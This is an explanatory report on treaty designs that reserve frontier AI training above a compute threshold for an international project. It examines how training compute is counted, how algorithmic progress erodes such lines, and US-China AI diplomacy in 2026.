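# Designing successive reserved capability lines for frontier AI development

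## What a reserved capability line is and who has proposed one

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would give one international project the sole right to develop the most powerful systems, while companies, universities and individual states could work freely below a set limit. The philosopher William MacAskill put the idea into treaty language in an appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who now do it. His draft would create "Intelsat for AGI", an intergovernmental body modelled on the organisation that ran international communications satellites from the 1960s. Member states would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP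 without the body's approval, and the body could change that figure later.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, a process that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The figure in MacAskill's draft is 100,000 times larger. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach it, running continuously at the chip's rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second. In practice it would take longer, because chips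 seldom run at full speed.

A reserved line is a limit above which only the exclusive project may develop AI. The exclusive project is the international body that holds this right (some proposals call it a consortium), and outside developers are all the companies, states and researchers who must stay below the line. A treaty can add a monitored band, a range just under the line where outside developers may work only with prior approval or under supervision. An increase is one upward move of the line. If states raised it from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, outside developers could work in the range between the two figures, which was previously open only to the project.

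MacAskill's draft fits these definitions only roughly. In his summary of the plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project. Under the treaty text, however, a member may train above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and overseers can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research and development (R&D) to any meaningful degree. Read literally, this makes the range above 10^27 FLOP a monitored band with no upper limit, and the only capability reserved for the project is automating AI R&D. The threshold also applies to countries that never join, which receive a share of the profits and access to the project's models only if they have not tried to train above it without permission.

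### Four proposals and their figures

The plainest proposal for an exclusive project is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). They wanted one highly secure facility to be the only institution in the world permitted to train advanced models, and a global moratorium on all other training runs above a fixed size. They argued that auditing a finished model comes too late because a system may improve rapidly during training. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would be exempt. They suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP, based on the compute that frontier models used at the time. They also sketched two thresholds. National authorities would have to supervise runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" and would prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" by default. *Taking control* (2023) paired the same consortium with a global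 compute cap so that the consortium could do its research without having to race anyone.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), of the Future of Life Institute, proposes caps without any exclusive project. He would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a finished system runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, which corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips working at once. In his example of how a government could start, developers in the United States would also have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Under the tiers in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, a model that exceeds either cap is off limits to everyone until states agree internationally to lift the cap. In a footnote, he says he would also endorse a rival plan that sends all frontier work through a single international entity, though he thinks it would take more political will than his own.

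Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go furthest. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets a monitored band from 10^22 up to that limit. A developer planning a run in the band must report it beforehand, hand over the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give officials supervised access to the data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and they check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same figures and a wider governing council. It is more lenient about runs in the band, which count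 as approved if the agency has not replied within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

| Proposal | Starting figure | Second limit | Provision for changing the figure | Exclusive project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC, 2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Lower threshold for mandatory oversight, no figure given | Lower it over time as algorithms improve | Yes |
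| Aguirre (March 2025) | 10^27 FLOP for training | 10^20 FLOP per second for running | "Adjustable as appropriate"; an international agency could lower it, or raise it if that were safe | No, a cap on everyone |
| Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | A technical body may modify it, subject to veto by the United States or China | No, but the end of the ban may involve one |
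| Forethought (January 2026) | 10^27 FLOP | None in FLOP; runs above the line need approval and a check against automated AI R&D | May vary with knowledge of AI capabilities and with better algorithms; the project decides | Yes |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since Aguirre counts data preparation and fine-tuning towards a model's total and, for a small model trained on a larger one's output, the larger model's training as well. Even so, the highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, mostly because the writers set their lines at different points relative to existing models. Aguirre's cap was larger than any training run known to him in March 2025, so it would have allowed existing models and blocked only larger ones. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs slightly below the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, had taken about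 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by their count between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. Developers had released the weights of many of these, so they could not be recalled under any treaty, and the proposal therefore limits further training separately. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for a cap below existing practice.

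All four proposals define the line in terms of compute, although compute itself is not the underlying concern. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they use compute as a proxy because a regulator can estimate the number of operations before training, whereas nobody can confidently predict the model's abilities.

### A joint project or a ban

The last column of the table reflects a disagreement about whether anyone should work above the line at all. MacAskill argues for an exclusive project because a monopoly, even a short one, gives its holder room to slow down. He thinks the ability to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable if AI begins to speed up its own improvement. He also argues that a developer without close rivals can guard its model weights more easily. The drawbacks he lists are slower and worse decisions by a large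 bureaucracy, less innovation, and above all the concentration of power, which is why he wants a coalition of democracies and limits on the leading country. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Scher and colleagues reject the joint project as a first step because they think no one, whether a company or an international body, yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue human aims. But the conditions they say might justify lifting their restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving such problems, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. Their ban could therefore end in something close to MAGIC. Aguirre leaves the matter more open, saying that humanity may later choose to build a controllable form of AGI, if one proves possible, after a global and inclusive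 discussion.

The two plans with an exclusive project differ over its pace. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, expand their abilities slowly, and stop building if the proof failed. Intelsat for AGI would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to stay far ahead of competitors, and would eventually build superintelligence. How far the line can later be raised depends heavily on the project's pace, because a cautious project may have little experience with the capabilities that outside developers are waiting to develop.

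### How little the proposals say about raising the line

The table's column on changing the figure covers nearly everything the four texts contain about a sequence of lines, and much of it concerns lowering the figure. Hausenloy and colleagues provide only for lowering the threshold, since better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less compute. MacAskill gives two reasons for a change in a single parenthesis, and one of them, better algorithms, is also a reason to lower the figure. Aguirre allows for a rise, in one short sentence, if the international agency judges it safe "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". Scher and colleagues supply more procedure than the others, including an emergency power, suited to tightening the rules, for the head of the technical body to change a threshold at once for thirty days when delay would create a security risk.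 Their conditions for relaxing the rules cover only ending the whole halt, with no intermediate steps.

None of the four specifies how large an increase should be, how long states should wait between increases, or what evidence should trigger one. They also leave open whether the figure should hold a level of capability constant, which needs to be settled first. If a given capability needs less compute every year, a line that stays at 10^27 FLOP already admits stronger models each year, and raising it would benefit outside developers further. Even a modest cut in the number may leave them better off than before.

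These proposals still contain parts that could be used to design successive lines. MacAskill checks for automated AI R&D, the most sensitive capability, separately from the compute figure, so a treaty could in principle raise one limit while leaving the other in place. He also sets a deadline for replacing his interim treaty with definitive arrangements, which is five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Under the MIRI draft's monitored band, inspectors see every medium-sized run, so they can track what capabilities a given amount of compute produces and propose new thresholds. MAGIC would have to prove safety before each expansion, and that rule could be extended to outside developers, though Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose this.

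### Where governments stand in November 2026

No government has adopted a reserved line, and current public commitments are much weaker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These provisions concern how a company supervises itself and do not limit what it may train.

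Four days earlier the White House had announced a dialogue with China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' wording. Both texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House maintained that the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

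The talks became more concrete in November. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would matter a good deal to any line based on what models can do, and this is probably the closest that official talks have come to discussing such a line. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there the same day, Trump opposed global rules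 that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That commitment covers the use of AI systems but not their development.

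All of these compute lines would require states to track chips together, but chips are a point of conflict. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough from Shenzhen and said Xi and Trump would next meet at the December G20 summit in Miami.

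## Lines measured in training compute

Drafters of a reserved line usually start with compute because, as Scher and colleagues note, a regulator can estimate it before training. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that such estimates are possible because training can cost millions of dollars, so developers settle the design, the amount of data and the number of chips in advance. A 2025 study for the European Commission with the same title, by Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, recommends that developers notify the regulator when they commit their chips to a run, which typically happens three to four weeks before training begins.

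Inspectors can also count the chips that a compute line depends on. Training near the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Companies that rent out chips know how many each customer uses and for how long, so they could check a declared compute total without seeing the model's design or data.

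Finally, compute has tracked capability, though loosely. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute increases, a pattern known as a scaling law. Lower error leads to useful or dangerous abilities much less regularly. According to Erben and colleagues, compute weakly predicts a model's average score over many tasks and does not reliably predict its score on any single one. That is a serious weakness for a reserved line, because its proponents worry about particular abilities, such as automating AI research.

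### From FLOP to chips and months

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, gives a formula for a run's compute:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, U is utilisation (the average share of peak speed that the chips reach) and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

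If the same cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips runs at 35% utilisation instead of full speed, it performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, given a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days and 10^27 FLOP in 29 million seconds, or about 330 days. The table repeats the calculation for other lines and adds the rental cost, using the price of $1.80 per H100 per hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 and called rather optimistic.

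| Line | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 hours | 370 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 days | 3,700 | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33 days | 37,000 | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 330 days | 370,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 9 years | 3.7 million | $14 billion |

A tenfold increase in the line therefore allows ten times the chips or ten times the months. How much a developer gains depends on how many chips it owns. Raising the line from 10^26 to 10^27 would allow the owner of this cluster almost a year of training that the treaty had previously forbidden. Raising it again to 10^28 would not help that owner for now, because it would have too few chips to use the higher limit. Only a developer with millions of chips could do so, though falling prices gradually bring more developers within reach of the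 new range. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

Low lines are hard to enforce. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, the owner of a large cluster could exceed the limit overnight, so inspectors would have to monitor the cluster's chips continuously.

Regulators can check the chip-based figure against a second estimate. For most large language models of standard design, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them would point to an error or a false declaration. They also recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

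The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly declare 8 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that passed 10^27. This error matters little when crossing a threshold only triggers a notification, but a lot when crossing is forbidden.

### First filter or prohibition

In 2024 Heim and Koessler defended a more modest use of compute, as a first filter for regulators to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. They compared this to American environmental regulation, in which officials carry out a full risk assessment only after a contaminant passes a set concentration. They argued that compute is cheap to measure and that a threshold based on it is hard to evade. A developer can tune a model to a particular test without changing much else, but one who cuts training compute while using the same algorithms gets a weaker model. A threshold also leaves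 out small firms, which cannot afford such large training runs.

Heim and Koessler acknowledged the limits of training compute as a proxy for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. They concluded that a measure this crude should trigger only light duties, such as notification and testing, and that the test results should determine what a developer must do next.

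Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thought even this too generous. She argued that no government had justified its chosen figure, that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and that the measure was easy to game. Her clearest example was a separate American threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors, while a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Hooker proposed a threshold reset each year to a percentile of newly released models, combined with an index of several risk measures.

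Part of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, not training compute. She showed small models overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and in two years the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77%. But a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. In the Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on about eleven times as much text. Hooker's comparisons also set newer models against older ones. They are good evidence that a fixed line admits stronger models as methods improve, but much weaker evidence on whether compute separates strong from weak models trained in the same year.

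Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That reasoning became outdated after developers learned, around September 2024, to make much better use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on such later training. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the weights, and they say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

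A reserved line goes further than either side of the 2024 argument because it would use training compute, the same crude measure, to forbid work outright. Any error in the measure would then either block a harmless project or let through the kind of model the treaty was meant to reserve.

### What goes into the total

A model's total training compute depends on which stages of work a treaty counts, so the same project may fall on either side of the line. Suppose a developer works under a line of 10^27 FLOP. It uses 6 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, which together fall below the line. It uses another 3 × 10^26 to have an existing model write synthetic data (artificial text for the new model to learn from), and counting this puts the total above the line. The existing model is stronger than anything the developer could train by itself, and took 2 × 10^27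 FLOP to train.

| Counting rule | Total | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler advised | 6 × 10^26 | Below |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^26 | Below |
| European Commission | 1.1 × 10^27 | Above |
| European Commission, if the developer first publishes the synthetic data | 8 × 10^26 | Below |
| Aguirre, who also counts the stronger model's training | 3.1 × 10^27 | Above |

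The fourth row follows from an exception in the Commission's rule. Developers must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If they generate 100 samples and keep ten, they must count the computation for all 100. They do not have to count the computation behind publicly available synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Under a ban, a developer could use this exception to lower its count by posting its data online before training on it.

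Whether a model's compute total includes the training of stronger models it learned from matters most where an exclusive project exists. Training a model on the outputs of a better one, called distillation, passes on much of the better model's ability at a small fraction of the original cost. The Commission does not count the better model's training toward the new model's total. If a treaty did the same and the exclusive project sold access to its systems, outside developers could train models on the outputs and approach the reserved level while staying well below the compute line. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns for similar reasons that distillation and small specialised models may soon make FLOP thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

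Aguirre's rule closes the gap in principle, but it would be difficult to enforce because inspectors would have to establish where billions of words of training text came from. The exclusive project could probably do more by limiting how much text any customer can draw from its models and by recording who bought it.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a new purpose, raises the question of when an altered model counts as a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. But a treaty that copied it without counting successive modifications together would let three developers in turn each add 30% to the training compute of a model just under the line, ending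 with more than twice the permitted amount. The MIRI draft avoids this with a separate limit on further training.

Applying even a clear rule takes judgement. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) applies the Commission's formula to a family of models. During reinforcement learning, 32 additional chips ran a language model that graded the answers, and the developers counted those chips separately for the whole of each stage. The Commission excludes the compute used to train such a grader, so another developer might argue for excluding the compute used to run it too. For their larger model, the developers used utilisation rates measured while training the smaller one.

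### When a stronger model uses less compute

GPT-5 is the strongest challenge so far to using training compute as a measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The exact numbers are uncertain, but Epoch AI considered the ordering very likely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the trend of earlier GPT models.

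Epoch AI explained the reversal with an example budget. Under the older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on everything after it. With the new reinforcement learning techniques, the developer could match that performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million afterward. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate from limited data, and its size varies between tests. Still, if governments had drawn a reserved line between the two models, they would have restricted the weaker one to the exclusive project while letting outside developers build the stronger one.

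Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. Developers could multiply their spending on the later stages at little extra cost because they had started from so little. Once those stages take up a large part of the budget, tripling spending on them nearly triples the total, and Epoch AI thought that point was about a year away. It therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would need more compute than GPT-4.5. On this account, a compute line constrains developers much less whenever researchers discover a new stage of training that is still cheap to expand, and some of that constraint returns as spending on the stage grows. Developers below the line can still use the improvement.

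The estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, and its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The Commission does not count exploratory research because, in its view, such research improves a model only through what people learn from it. An outside developer could therefore do thousands of experiments, each far below the line, and use the findings to get more from its one permitted run. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training.

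### Computation at run time

A line on training compute also doesn't count the computation a developer uses to run the finished model. Developers can have a model write out long chains of reasoning, or produce hundreds of answers and select the best. Hooker cites estimates, as do Heim and Koessler, that improvements made after the main training run, including techniques of this kind, can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^27, which is twice the line in MacAskill's draft.

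*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that running a model sometimes uses as much compute as a small training run, and concludes that training thresholds are useful for screening but not sufficient as a whole regime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that monitors can currently tell training from ordinary use by their different patterns of activity on chips, but that these patterns may converge as methods change.

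Adding run-time compute to the measure is awkward. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute, which it describes as imperfect. A regulator can fix the training figure before a run begins, but run-time compute depends on how each user later operates the model, so the same weights could be below the line at one company and above it at another. Aguirre's separate cap on running speed is easier to apply but loose. A system running at his limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for one day would perform almost 9 × 10^24 operations on a single problem, more than the entire training of DeepSeek-V3.

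A training line is still useful, because heavy computation at run time must be repeated for every task and needs chips that inspectors can locate. It mainly benefits outside developers rich enough to own large clusters, and inspectors would be monitoring those developers under a treaty anyway. The risk grows if those developers train their next model on the answers this computation produces, but the Commission's rule on private synthetic data would at least count that computation toward the new model's training total.

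### What a compute line can reserve

A compute line can reserve the largest training runs for the exclusive project. Under a line of 10^27 FLOP, only that project could commit 370,000 H100-class chips to a single three-month run, and other states would have a fair chance of noticing if someone else tried. This gives the project an advantage, because at any given moment the same methods work better with more compute. But the line cannot reserve a level of ability. Outside developers can reach the same level later through distillation, better training stages or heavy use at run time, and Scher and colleagues note that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year.

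A monitored band below a reserved line would cover part of the capability gained after pre-training. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators add a margin of about one order of magnitude for these improvements. With a reserved line at 10^27 operations, their margin would place all outside training runs above 10^26 under approval or supervision.

A wide band would burden inspectors. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 if developers continue as they have. Even if a treaty stopped the largest of them, the rest could well outnumber the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold should select for scrutiny. A narrower band would need fewer inspectors, but it would miss more of the models that are more capable than their training compute suggests.

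## How better algorithms erode a compute line

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, so a line that stays at 10^27 FLOP allows better models every year. They track this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a level of ability took 10^27 FLOP when a treaty began, and better methods later reduce that to 5 × 10^26. Efficiency has doubled, so a developer who uses the full 10^27 FLOP with the new methods has 2 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

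The rate of erosion follows from this definition. Let C0 be the line on the day the treaty starts, C(t) the written figure after t years, and g the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The effective compute open to outside developers after t years is

E(t) = C(t) × g^t

If states leave the figure at C0, outside developers gain a factor of g every year without anyone deciding that they should. If states want to reserve the same capability throughout, E(t) has to stay at C0, which requires

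C(t) = C0 / g^t

States may instead want to let outside developers advance at a chosen pace. If s is the factor by which E(t) should grow each year, then

C(t) = C0 × (s / g)^t

The written figure rises only if s is larger than g. If g is 3 and s is 2, states would open new capability to outside developers every year while cutting the number in the treaty by a third each time, from 10^27 to about 3 × 10^26 after three years. Few readers of the treaty would recognise that as an increase in permitted capability. With the same g, a government that doubled the written figure each year, perhaps thinking this cautious, would multiply the effective compute open to outside developers by six annually.

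### Estimates of the yearly gain

Everything in these formulas depends on g, and published estimates of it run from about 1.3 to 60.

The most cited figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. In this law, each passing year acts like extra data and extra parameters. The compute needed to predict the next word with a given accuracy halved about every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7, usually rounded to 3. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a g between 6.3 and 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts g between two and six, which matches this interval.

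*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers needed models built by the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for only three such families, all generations of Meta's LLaMA. Their central estimate of g is 6, with a full range of 1 to 50. Taken separately, the families give 5, 4 and 20. The researchers distrusted the family that gives 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate rose to 9 when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

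MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year* (2025) instead estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each of several scores on a composite index, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a g of 16, and an average using subjective weights gives about 60. After considering other studies as well, MIRI settled on 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

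| Source | Yearly gain g | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training; leaves out distilled models |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 | Catching up with a capability that exists, distillation included |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | One researcher's judgement, later stages of training included |

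The last row is the broadest recent estimate, and the Epoch AI researcher behind it warned that the number might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, estimates that improvements to the core learning methods since 2018, apart from the transformer (the network design behind current language models), have probably saved less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30% a year. That figure excludes better data, which the post treats as a separate and important source of gains.

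### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate counts. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it misses the roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI credits to the first models trained to reason at length. Distillation makes a similar difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from while using 3% of the compute. MIRI counts such savings as progress, while the 2025 paper tries to remove them.

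The data are also thin. Developers seldom publish training compute, and benchmarks go out of date within a year or two. The data for one of MIRI's capability levels imply that the compute needed to reach it falls 30,000-fold a year, partly because Grok 3 reached that level first with an enormous amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. A commenter on the full post argued that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model cut the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median seems more robust. The 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make the measured growth rate up to nine times too fast.

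The argument under MIRI's post ended closer to agreement, with the critic accepting that a factor of 3 is too low for catching up. The critic forecast that by 29 September 2026 a developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using only around 3 × 10^23. That would be a saving of nearly 13 times in one year, while MIRI forecast 20 times. The date has passed, so researchers can now check both forecasts against the models released since.

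The catch-up rate matters more for a reserved line, because once the exclusive project has built a model above the line, states will want to know how soon outside developers can match it while staying below the line. MIRI measured this rate, but in a market where developers learn from one another's models and publications. An exclusive project that guarded its methods and limited access to its outputs would presumably slow the catch-up. A g near 60 is therefore too high a default for a well-guarded project, and a g of 3 is too low for one that sells its models widely.

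### What holding the line still would require

The next table applies C(t) = C0 / g^t, with C0 = 10^27 FLOP. Its last column gives the time until the line falls to what 16 H100-class chips can perform in a year, about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of fewer than 16 such chips unmonitored.

| Yearly gain g | Line after one year | Line after three years | Years until 16 chips could reach it |
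|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^21 | 2.0 |

If g is 6, a line set above every model that existed in early 2025 would fall after three years to less than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If g is 60, the line would fall far enough to forbid ordinary academic work, since even the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines took about 25 times as much compute as the line would then allow.

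How soon a small cluster can reach the capability a line is meant to reserve also depends on where the line starts. A line of 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, is only four times what 16 chips can do in a year. The capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the line is set would come within reach of a year-long run on those chips after about 15 months if g is 3, or nine months if g is 6.

The last column probably makes the problem look more urgent than it is, because it assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned against that assumption in 2024. Their trend implied a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no saving that large in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that anyone could train very small models to match much larger ones. A more recent comparison also suggests slower progress at small scale. A model called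 nanochat matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, for about a 600th of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of about six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold gain over seven years, or a g of about 1.9. This is only one example, but its g is well below what MIRI found for recent models trained with far more compute, even though it includes the benefit of much better data.

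If the line stayed fixed, outside developers would advance more slowly than the frontier does now. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. On their scale, the best models gain 0.55 points a year from more compute and better methods together, and better methods alone would add about 0.3. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With a fixed amount of compute, developers would need about three and a half years to cover that distance at 0.3 points a year, or roughly two to ten years across Ho and colleagues' range of 0.1 to 0.5.

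### Sudden jumps

Improvements also arrive less evenly than a yearly rate suggests. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced networks that read text one word at a time, chiefly the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and estimated that the new design did the same work with 7.2 times less compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At the usual rate of progress, a gain of 7.2 times would take nearly two years.

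After an idea of that size, a line of 10^27 FLOP would permit what previously took 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP. To restore the line's original effect, states would have to cut it at once to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If they kept to a schedule that assumed threefold progress a year, they would need almost two years to absorb the jump, and ordinary progress would continue in the meantime. Scher and colleagues consider such jumps especially dangerous because they may come with little warning, whereas steady threefold progress a year would give states plenty of notice that their line was failing.

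Regulators could watch published test results for an acceleration in progress. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data in 2025 and usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Their method raised false alarms in 38% of the runs with no acceleration, so an alarm could justify an investigation but hardly an automatic cut. When applied to real models, the method placed a break in April 2024, after which capability grew almost twice as fast as before. A schedule that states wrote in 2023 from the previous decade's data would already have been out of date.

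Automating AI R&D could change the rate far more. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that if AI systems took over the research, there would be about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year. A line meant to hold capability constant would then have to fall from 10^27 to 10^22 FLOP within twelve months. The newsletter adds that the need for more training compute would probably prevent this, though that need is disputed.

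### Whether better algorithms need more compute

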